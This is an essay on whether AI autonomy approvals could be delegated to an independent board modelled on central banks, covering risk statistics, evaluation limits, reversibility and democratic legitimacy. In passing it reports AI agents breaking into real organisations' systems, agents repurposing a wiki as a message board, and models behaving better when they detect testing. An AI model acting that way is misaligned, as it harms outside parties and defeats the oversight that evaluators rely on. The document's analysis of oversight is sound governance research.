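Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, which address dangers that build up across many banks as well as those at individual banks. Mehta's early warning system would watch for similar dangers across the AI systems that laboratories use internally, since reviewing one model at a time could miss a weakness that they all share.

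### Certificates for autonomy and a target for its pace

In 2025, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang made the proposal that comes closest to a system for approving increases in AI autonomy. They described five levels of autonomy, defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the lowest level, the operator directs the work and the agent helps when asked, while at the highest, the observer can only watch the agent and stop it if something goes wrong. An outside body would review evidence from an agent's developer and issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which the agent could work in a particular setting.

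At the card payment company described earlier, the engineer who reads every change is an approver. If the agent had a certificate for the observer level that covered only the wording and layout of web pages, the engineer could stop checking those changes but would still need to check changes to the payment code. If the company gave the agent new tools, the old certificate might no longer apply.

A level of autonomy describes how closely a person supervises the agent, not how much damage the agent might do, so the certifier would still need a limit on acceptable harm. The three researchers offered certificates as a use for their five levels, but they did not design an institution to set that limit. They also did not settle who would pay the certifier or who could overrule it.

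ARI's blueprint proposes a useful measure of the same thing. Developers would report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated and what share of the AI's unsupervised work a person had checked. For the payment company, that share would be 5% if engineers kept checking one change in twenty. But the rule would cover only AI research, and a company would not need permission to let the share fall.

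An informal sketch for a "global central bank for AI" borrows more literally from monetary policy. The bank would aim to automate between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year, and could limit computing hardware if automation went faster. At 0.6 points a year, AI's share of the economy would take 80 years to rise from 2% to 50%. If the share instead doubled every two years, the same rise would take a little over nine years.

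A target for the automation rate would be as simple as an inflation target, but statisticians don't publish an automation rate the way they publish a price index. To produce one, they would have to decide, for example, how to count a lawyer who edits contracts drafted by AI. The rate would also be a poor measure of danger, because a few AI agents controlling a power grid could do enormous harm while automating almost none of the economy.

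### Which designs have a legislated goal

The table compares the designs on the same questions. Some answers for bank-style supervision assume that it would follow the practice for banks.

| Design | Who sets the goal | Who decides on a system | Can the body block it? | Who pays | Who can overrule or dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's private regulator | Congress sets the scope; the board and agency set the standard | Private staff and board | Yes | Sellers of computing power | The agency can overrule; only the board can dismiss its members |
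| Google's and Hassabis's standards body | Largely the body itself | Technical experts | Probably, once membership is compulsory | AI companies | A federal supervisor |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress lists the risks | The developer | No | Taxpayers | Cabinet member and president |
| ARI's blueprint | Congress lists the risks; the regulator sets the minimum | The regulator | Yes, subject to the courts | Taxpayers, and developers for private checks | Courts can overrule; the president can dismiss |
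| Bank-style supervision | Congress, in broad terms | Examiners and their leaders | Probably | AI companies | The president |
| Autonomy certificates | Undecided | An outside certifier | Only if a law requires certificates | Undecided | Undecided |
| Global central bank for AI | Its designers suggest a number; no world legislature exists to adopt it | A global body | It could slow automation | Undecided | Undecided |

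ARI's blueprint comes closest to a legislated goal. Congress would write the five risks into law, and the regulator could add to the list but not remove anything. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if better methods kept people just as safe, but it could not let safety margins fall below those of the previous review. It would be like a central bank that could lower its inflation target but never raise it. Even if the first standards turned out to be needlessly strict, the regulator could not accept more risk in return for large benefits.

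Congress could correct that, and would have to return to the subject because the whole law would expire after nine years. The Federal Reserve has not faced that kind of compulsory vote since 1927. The expiration date would also give AI companies a deadline for lobbying for weaker rules.

Thomas's law would give the private body a defined scope and a duty to enforce its rules. The body and the agency would still decide how likely a catastrophe must be before they refuse a model. OpenAI can avoid that question only because CAISI would never refuse a model under its plan. In all three plans, Congress would name the dangers but leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable and how to weigh it against the benefits.

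### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress had not created any of these bodies by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had reached no consensus and that Donald Trump still opposed regulation. His administration had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

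On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company that trains advanced models is supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its own board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies' pledge mentions possible future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, the companies choose how much risk to accept, and no outsider can stop a release.

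The government had not given up control, however. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described a framework that officials had still not published in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. The United States thus had something close to approval of AI models, but no public goal by which anyone could judge the decisions.

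One small self-regulatory plan was still active. On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to consider standards that would require yearly independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards (Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026)). A stock exchange can propose such rules without a new act of Congress, but its listing standards bind only companies that choose to list there.

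## Whether the performance of central banks would carry over to AI approvals

None of the proposed AI boards has started work, so the case that one would decide well rests mainly on comparison with older bodies such as central banks. Central banks have had advantages that an AI board would share for only some increases in autonomy. They aim at an inflation figure that statisticians publish every month, and they took over interest-rate decisions from ministers, who have an obvious motive to misuse them. Most economists share a rough theory of how interest rates work, and rate-setters meet often enough to correct a mistake.

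### A ceiling on risk compared with an inflation figure

Monthly inflation figures are informative even in a quiet year, because they can show that inflation is a few tenths of a point too high or too low. A board charged with keeping catastrophic risk below a legal ceiling would have much less information. In most years it would learn only that no catastrophe had happened, and it would probably see the same thing if the risk were many times higher than the law allowed.

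Suppose the law allows an AI system working without sign-off at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If the true chance is p, the probability of no accidents in n system-years (one system running for one year is one system-year) is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident, the board rules out every value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% probability. Since e^(−pn) falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3, the highest risk the board can't rule out is about 3/n. Getting that down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 system-years without an accident, or about 47,000 with one accident.

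The table applies this to some invented cases.

| What the board watches | Ceiling | Clean record needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 web-page changes a day at one company | 1 serious outage per 1,000 changes | 3,000 changes | 30 working days |
| 1,000 agents | 1 catastrophe per 10,000 system-years | 30,000 system-years | 30 years |
| 100,000 agents | The same | The same | Under 4 months |
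| All the country's agents, counted as one system | 1 catastrophe per 10,000 years | 30,000 years | 30,000 years |

A popular agent could build up the record in the third row in one season only if each copy counted as a separate trial, but all the copies would run the same model. A rare event that exposes a flaw in one copy may expose it in all of them on the same day, so four months without a catastrophe among 100,000 copies could be little more evidence of safety than four months without one from a single copy. A new version of the model also restarts the count. And a ceiling for each system is a strange way to limit catastrophes, because 100,000 agents that only just met it would cause ten a year. A legislature would more likely want a limit for all of them together, and no board could confirm from experience that the agents met it.

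Overseers could not easily tell from a catastrophe whether the board had been careless or unlucky, because agents that exactly met the risk ceiling would still have about a 10% chance of causing one in their first 1,000 system-years.

The board could instead count smaller incidents, which happen more often, but it would need to know what share of them turn into catastrophes. If the share were one in 1,000, the ceiling would be equivalent to one incident every ten system-years, and 30 system-years without an incident would be enough to show that a system met it. If the share were actually one in 50, a system with one incident every ten system-years would carry twenty times the risk the ceiling allows, and the board's statistics would look the same. Estimating that share would require several of the catastrophes the board is meant to prevent.

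Incident rates also depend heavily on what one counts. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, and 43 runs are enough to put the underlying rate between roughly 11% and 35%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's own records, which found four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. That is one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from settings where a break-in was unlikely, so a company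 seeking approval could truthfully report a much lower rate by including them.

Unlike inflation figures, AI incidents mostly come to light when the company responsible looks for them and reports them. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and says OpenAI seems to have known about it many months before disclosing it. An approval body would need its own access to companies' records, much as a tax inspector does.

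Test scores are quicker to obtain than incident counts, but they are a less direct measure of what the board cares about. Anderljung and Korinek similarly argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that the amount of computing power used in training is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for the risk. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, publishes a score called the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. A METR note (2026) by one of the score's main authors warned against reading it as the number of hours an agent can work without supervision, and said that many people overstate its precision. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that about 34% of the tasks in the collection behind the score have public solutions, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

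Companies' own risk reports mostly avoid numbers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, went from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026. It is hard to say whether either rating is compatible with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

### Pressure to approve and pressure to refuse

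Governments could be tempted to break promises about AI approvals, as they are with promises of low inflation. If a government announced that it would refuse any agent that exceeds the ceiling, companies that believed it would not spend money on agents that could not pass. But companies may expect that no government will leave a finished system idle once jobs and pension savings depend on it. They would then build it anyway, like the householders in Kydland and Prescott's example who build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them. Once the system exists, even a minister who meant the announcement has good reasons to approve it.

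The sums involved make this plausible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, one of its critics. The list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. A board whose members would gain nothing from an approval could make the original announcement easier to believe.

Elections add to the temptation, perhaps more than they do in monetary policy. If a step carries a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of a disaster within a four-year term is about 4%, while the benefits can start at once. Inflation usually appears within a year or two, when the minister who caused it may still be in office.

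Competition between companies is a reason for regulation, but not for insulating the regulator as a central bank is insulated. Anderljung and Korinek expected developers to face strong incentives to deploy models widely, even without adequate safeguards, to recover what they had spent. Calvin's list gives this some support. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk, and it commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended dropping the commitments as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the comment better. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying the release of a Mythos model. If each company would wait provided its rivals did, they need a common rule and somebody to enforce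 it, which an ordinary regulator under a minister could do.

After a scare, the political pressure is to refuse AI autonomy rather than approve it. In September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter, told it that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A minister would have taken a serious political risk by approving a large autonomy step that week, but little risk by refusing one, since nobody can point to the particular outage that a faster repair would have shortened. Companies also react to scares. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after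 the year's incidents.

Rogoff's remedy for inflation, a central banker stricter about inflation than society is, relies on knowing which way governments err. If ministers approve AI autonomy too readily in calm years and refuse it too readily after accidents, a board that is stricter than society will correct the first mistake and make the second worse. Insulating the board from political pressure could still help with both, by letting it apply the same standard before and after an accident.

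But the board would have its own bias. An accident with an agent it had approved could end its members' careers, whereas nobody would find out if it had wrongly refused a safe one. The wish for esteem that is supposed to keep central bankers loyal to their mandate would therefore push the board towards refusing. The Bank of England's inflation target guards against a one-sided bias because the Governor has to write a letter when inflation is too low as well as when it is too high. A ceiling on risk would not make the board explain itself for being too cautious. The legislature could partly correct this by requiring the board to estimate and publish the benefits lost through its refusals and delays.

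By Alesina and Tabellini's criteria, approving AI autonomy suits a bureaucrat in some respects, because the task is technical and a few rich companies have a great deal at stake. It suits a bureaucrat less well if public opinion about AI is still changing. Opinion seems to be changing, since few people had heard of runaway agents at the start of the year and the Senate was holding hearings on them by the end.

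### How much the testers know

Bernanke found that central banks forecast badly after the pandemic, so AI approvers can't be held to a standard of perfect knowledge. But hardly any economist doubts that higher interest rates lower inflation, and a bad forecast shows up in the published figures within months. People who test AI models agree on less. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that models may do well on companies' benchmarks only because training taught them to.

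Three METR staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

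The argument that agents can be approved because they aren't capable of much harm gets weaker with each new model. It also depends on someone establishing the limits of what they can do, which is becoming difficult. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It still judged, relying partly on information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A board that had approved agents on this argument in the summer would have had trouble making it again that winter.

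The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and an approval body with legal powers could demand much more evidence. METR got much more the following month, when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So better access helped, but the experts could still disagree about whether a threshold set in advance had been reached. The equivalent for a central bank would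 be economists who had all the price data and could not agree whether inflation was above 2%.

Outsiders are also in a poor position to check. One of Tucker's conditions for delegation is that experts outside the agency can judge whether its tools work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. A board could adopt this rule, though companies would raise the same objection about trade secrets.

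A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Economics has no close parallel, since shops don't lower their prices when statisticians collect them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that this awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which gave METR the impression that they might have missed more. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had already passed without a major incident. A board that had to decide before release would not have had that evidence.

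The incidents of 2026 give a mixed picture of how well tests predict behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, so the tests had identified the right weaknesses, but they had not led anyone to expect break-ins at real organisations. The break-ins are also hard to interpret. In the four cases from Anthropic's own records, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, so these cases do not show how the models would have behaved if they had known the targets were real.

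One could reply that a board only has to do better than ministers and companies, who know no more than the experts do. This is a good reply, and I think it would be decisive if we could tell whether the board was doing better.

The evidence for central bank independence came from decades of inflation figures in dozens of countries. A board that guarded against AI catastrophes would produce no such figures, so people could only assume that it did better than a minister would.

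### Steps that a board can take back

A rate-setting committee can start to correct a mistake at its next meeting, though the damage takes longer to repair. Some steps in AI autonomy are also easy to reverse. If the card payment company's agent began to publish faulty web pages, the board could withdraw its approval and engineers could go back to reading every change the next morning. This would only work if the company still employed enough engineers, so a sensible board would make that a condition of approval.

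Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is the clearest case of an irreversible step, since anyone may keep a copy. People may also be able to remove a published model's safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's published models for less than $200.

Letting AI systems do AI research without supervision falls somewhere between these cases. A board could withdraw permission, but it could not take back the discoveries already made or the models already built with them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly become far more powerful. If a board met eight times a year, like the Monetary Policy Committee, the important events might take place between two meetings. Anthropic's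 *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, and an approval body would have to do the same.

A mistake also has to be noticed before it can be reversed. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, because the company's first search missed the relevant transcripts. According to the blog post on its risk report, a gap in a classifier, an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse, went unnoticed for eleven months. The Federal Reserve was also slow in 2021, but the inflation figures were public throughout and its critics could use them.

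*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) proposes a test for giving an AI system authority, which is that identifiable human institutions must be able to override it using only abilities they have. Rost had a superintelligent governing system in mind, but the test is also useful for much less capable systems. If a company could no longer run its payment code without the agent, or could find the agent's mistakes only by asking the agent, it could reverse its approval formally but not in practice.

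Granting autonomy in small steps is a natural precaution, but the added risks can accumulate because autonomy will mostly increase, whereas interest rates go up and down. If a board accepted a 10% rise in the accident rate at each of ten steps, the final rate would be 2.6 times the original. The board could avoid this by comparing each step with the original, fully supervised system instead of the previous step.

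### Where the model fits best

The case for copying central banks is strongest for narrow steps whose failures are frequent, easy to count and easy to undo, such as the web-page changes. If engineers kept reading a random one in twenty of the 2,000 changes made in a month, they would check about 100. If one change in 50 is bad, they would find about two bad changes a month at one company. Across a hundred similar companies, they would find about 200, enough to notice quickly if the rate doubled. Price indexes are also calculated from samples, and this isn't considered a flaw.

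The board could then publish a monthly failure rate for the whole class of agents, with a target set by a minister. It would explain publicly why the rate was too high or why companies were waiting too long for decisions, whenever either happened. It would handle hundreds of similar requests and learn from its mistakes. Outsiders could check its members' record, so the esteem mechanism could work. I see no reason why such a board should perform much worse than a central bank, and it might do better because failures would show up in days instead of years.

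A government would have simpler options for these steps, however. A company that publishes a broken web page loses customers, and a law that made it pay for other people's losses would give it a strong reason to keep its engineers checking the agent's work. The insulated board would be most useful where a failure would harm many outsiders and a well-connected company is pressing for approval, as might happen if the agent moved on to the payment code that thousands of shops rely on. Serious failures would be rarer there, so the board would need a longer trial with more companies to learn much about them.

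## Whether the legitimacy problems would carry over to AI approvals

An approval board that judged the payment code correctly would still be taking a risk on behalf of thousands of shops that never agreed to it. The democratic defence of central banks would justify this only if its four claims also held for the board: elected representatives chose the goal, pursuing it requires no new choices about values, overseers can judge the results, and the legislature can take the power back.

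### Who chooses the ceiling and who bears the risk

Under the main US plans, Congress would name the dangers but not the acceptable level of risk. Legislators who wanted to set that level themselves would have few examples to copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that established safety standards use explicit methods to set a tolerable level of risk, while AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance. It found no explicit limit and recommended a maximum probability and severity for each kind of harm. A law that copied capability thresholds would require precautions for the most capable models without limiting the risk that remained.

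Developers also often measure marginal risk, which is how much their model adds to the risk in some baseline case, and they choose different baselines. If five companies sell similar models, each can truthfully report that its own adds almost nothing to the danger from the other four, even when the five together are very dangerous. A legislature would therefore have to choose the baseline as well as the number.

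People could disagree widely about where to set the ceiling. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example. If the experts are even roughly right, the choice is between a strict ceiling that would stop much of the industry and a looser one that would allow dangers few other regulators tolerate, and technical skill can't settle which is better.

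Even defining a catastrophe involves a value judgment. The study's examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A board that counted either as one catastrophe would in effect value a life at $100,000, whereas US regulators usually value one at more than $10 million.

A ceiling also does not specify who bears the risk. Suppose a board may approve any system it expects to cause no more than ten deaths a year. One applicant's agent schedules hospital patients, who might die from its mistakes but also get treated sooner. Another applicant has driverless lorries, which save haulage firms money but mostly endanger other road users. Both systems meet the ceiling, so the board must either approve both or decide that the second is unfair. The lorries are probably more typical. The same experts thought that vulnerability to AI risks was spread widely across users and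 the public, while responsibility lay mainly with developers and those who govern them.

Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of the distributional choices that an insulated agency should not make. To illustrate settled public preferences, he contrasts financial stability with environmental policy, presumably because people disagree less about whether to avoid bank runs than about how much to give up for clean air. AI safety resembles both, because almost everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe but people disagree about how much to give up to prevent one.

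By his principles, the board could decide whether a system is below the ceiling, but the legislature would have to choose the ceiling and decide whether people who bear a risk must share in the benefits or receive compensation. A precise ceiling would also limit what a president could achieve by appointing lenient members, because they could interpret the evidence generously but could not change the ceiling.

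### When overseers can no longer judge

Legislators can oversee a central bank because central bankers, though more expert, think in much the same way as they do. Rost calls this condition cognitive comparability and argues that theories of legitimate government have always depended on it without stating it. The philosopher John Rawls required governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens could follow. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if they can effectively contest the decisions of those with power over them. Even Joseph Raz, who thought an authority could be legitimate when its subjects didn't understand its reasoning, required that they be able to check its record.

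Rost uses Bovens's scheme to explain how central banks stay accountable. Legislators with a few staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor about it, and replace her through the appointments process. These checks work separately, so legislators may question a governor closely even if her bank discloses little, and may decline to reappoint her even if she handles the hearings well.

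This separation can greatly reduce the chance that a serious error gets through. Suppose each of the three checks misses a serious error one time in five. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If the checks all depend on one ability, so that they fail on the same occasions, the figure is 20%. Real central banks fall somewhere in between, because a mistake that most economists share can mislead a governor, the people who question her and the minister who appoints her successor.

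Rost then imagines an AI system that far exceeds every human institution across a broad range of subjects and has authority over one limited task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Humans may suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its authority, and it at least tries to do its job. The three checks still fail together. Publishing its reasoning helps little if no human can follow it. Legislators can question it but can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so they don't know when to sanction it, and it may be able to evade sanctions anyway. Judging it by results is also unreliable, because it could predict and influence the measures people would use.

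Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it. Courts have already faced the first problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let its predictions determine sentences. Redacted evidence in AI companies' risk reports raises a similar problem, and better disclosure rules could fix much of it. Reasoning that people couldn't follow is a harder problem, and Rost thinks solving it would take a new theory of what counts as a justification.

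Rost defines the AI system as beyond its overseers' abilities, so a critic could object that it was certain to fail a test based on democratic theory. He replies that the test gives mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability. This shows that the test can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but his verdict on the superhuman system still follows fairly directly from his definition. He also considers only a single system, and accepts that several systems checking one another might do better. His account of how the checks fail is more useful than his verdict, because those checks could start to fail together long before any AI system exceeds every human institution.

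### How approval by people can turn into approval by AI

The approval bodies in the 2026 proposals would have human members, so Rost's argument about an AI system that holds power does not apply to them directly. But the members might come to rely on AI for the assessments they sign.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for rules on such delegation in administrative law, which lets US legislators and judges control agencies that know more than they do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates a major question. The agency has to consider the whole record of evidence, give its real reasons instead of ones it thought of later, and respond to public comments. A judge can check all this without knowing whether the decision was right.

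Caputo would apply similar rules to AI systems that help govern AI. He suggests some matters, such as critical risk thresholds, might have to stay with humans or with AI under close human direction. He is otherwise fairly optimistic, because researchers who examine a model's internal workings might learn more about its reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

One of Caputo's examples also shows how humans could lose control. Companies need thresholds for when a model should get a full risk assessment. He suggests that an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, which an accountable human would then accept or reject. But a human who can't repeat the research has little basis for rejecting the proposal.

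On an approval board this could happen gradually. The staff can't read a million transcripts of an agent's work, so they ask an AI model to pick out the worrying ones. Later they let it grade how serious those are, and then draft the findings. A board member reads two pages and signs. The law still names her as the decision-maker, and no one has voted to transfer her power.

| Check | Members examine the evidence | Members rely on an AI assessment | An AI system holds the power |
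|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The members publish their own reasons | The members publish reasons they may not have checked | People may be unable to follow the reasons |
| Questioning | A member can defend the decision | A member can repeat the assessment but perhaps not defend it | Legislators can't tell whether an answer is good |
| Consequences | A new member may decide differently | A new member gets the same assessment from the same model | Humans can withdraw the power only if they can manage without the system |

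Each of these changes in the board's own office is an autonomy step, so the legislature could require the board to approve and publish it, as the board would for a company. The board could also test how much it relies on AI by having members decide some applications before they see the AI's recommendation. If members then switch to the AI's answer almost every time they had disagreed with it, either the AI is nearly always right or the members have stopped deciding for themselves. Outside experts could re-examine those applications to find out which.

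### Whether a legislature can take the power back

Parliament could end the Bank of England's independence with one law, and a minister could set the interest rate the next morning. It could abolish an AI approval board just as easily, but the agents the board had approved would still be running. To take back control, a government would also need people who could do the agents' work. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that offices which automate their tasks may lose the staff who understood them, making the change steadily harder to reverse.

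McCallum worried that a government could revoke a central bank's independence too easily for anyone to trust it. With AI, the danger is that autonomy becomes too hard to revoke. Legislators choose how hard it is to repeal a central bank's statute, but the difficulty of doing without an AI system is never put to a vote and depends on thousands of separate decisions by companies to lay off staff or close old systems.

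*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet be unable to switch it off because the organisation has no workable alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that each gain in efficiency will deepen dependence until nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions would rationally decline to do it. It does not specify where that threshold lies for any real system.

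The US military provided a partial test in 2026. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for its classified networks, and the company refused to let the Pentagon use it for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. One official told Fortune (2026) that the leadership had "a whoa moment" when it realised how dependent it might be on one supplier. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), some staff delayed the change in the hope that the dispute would end, and others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

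The move took less time than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September, a little after the original deadline, that it was nearly complete. In October the technology chief of Palantir, a large military contractor, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir had built parts of its own military software with Claude, so he had an interest in saying that the change went smoothly.

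The episode is good evidence that a determined government can change suppliers within a year, even when many users object. It is much weaker evidence that a government could take a task back from AI altogether, because the Pentagon moved most of the work to other companies' models. If a legislature lost confidence in all such models at once, it would have no other supplier to switch to.

### Expiry dates, votes and citizen panels

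One remedy is to make approvals expire. Rost includes regular renewal in his imagined design, but he still expects the limits to erode, because legislators who see a system perform well will lawfully give it more to do, with democratic approval each time. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) proposes something similar for small AI systems run by libraries and other local bodies. A system's charter might last three years, after which the system would be retired unless the local board voted to keep it.

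If approvals for greater AI autonomy expired, the burden of proof would fall on the company seeking renewal rather than on its critics. But if letting an approval lapse would stop card payments across the country, the board will renew it regardless of the evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over. The board could therefore require the payment company to run for one day every few months with engineers checking every change, and refuse renewal if the company skipped the exercise.

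For steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, the legislature could vote before the board's approval took effect. This is an inference from Tucker's limits on what experts may decide. Such votes would have to be rare, since legislators have little time to study each case. The votes would also tend to delay useful systems along with dangerous ones.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress make the largest decision in advance. Their bill, described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing an advanced system and need the department's final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical advisers would assist the department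 but not make the decisions.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. None of the earlier proposals offers a legislated limit in this sense. But someone would still have to decide what counts as a broad range, and a strict official could plausibly apply the first part of the definition to models already on sale.

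Tucker's principles also allow for public overrides. For AI, the rules should probably depend on the direction of the override. A minister could halt an approved agent at once and ask Parliament to confirm the order within 28 days, as the Treasury must when it directs the Bank of England. If a minister wants to approve an agent that the board refused, Parliament should vote first, because the decision may be irreversible.

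Citizen panels could help choose the ceiling itself. Stanger describes how Taiwan's digital ministry responded to a wave of investment scams in 2024 that used AI-generated impersonations. The ministry recruited a representative group of 447 citizens by text-message lottery to discuss online what platforms should do. Support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 percentage points after participants considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. The government addressed several of the panel's concerns in law within months.

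*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a standing council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. Members would train for three months, then serve for two years and select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Companies would have to train models on one of these to win federal contracts. The choices would last two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them.

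A panel of this size can misrepresent the public by chance. If 55% of Americans would favour a stricter ceiling after studying the question, a simple random sample of 100 would contain a majority against it about 13% of the time. With 447 people, the chance would be about 2%. Experts would also keep much of their influence over Frazier's council, because they would prepare its training and evaluate the documents it chose from. Voters can't remove panel members either, so a panel's recommendation would have a better claim to authority if the legislature then voted on it.

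Frazier himself warns of "participation washing", in which consultation is only for show. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* makes the sharper criticism that formal channels for objections can make institutions look so responsible that they feel free to delegate even more. An approval body could guard against this by publishing how often objections change its decisions.

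### Whether companies or a president would have a better claim

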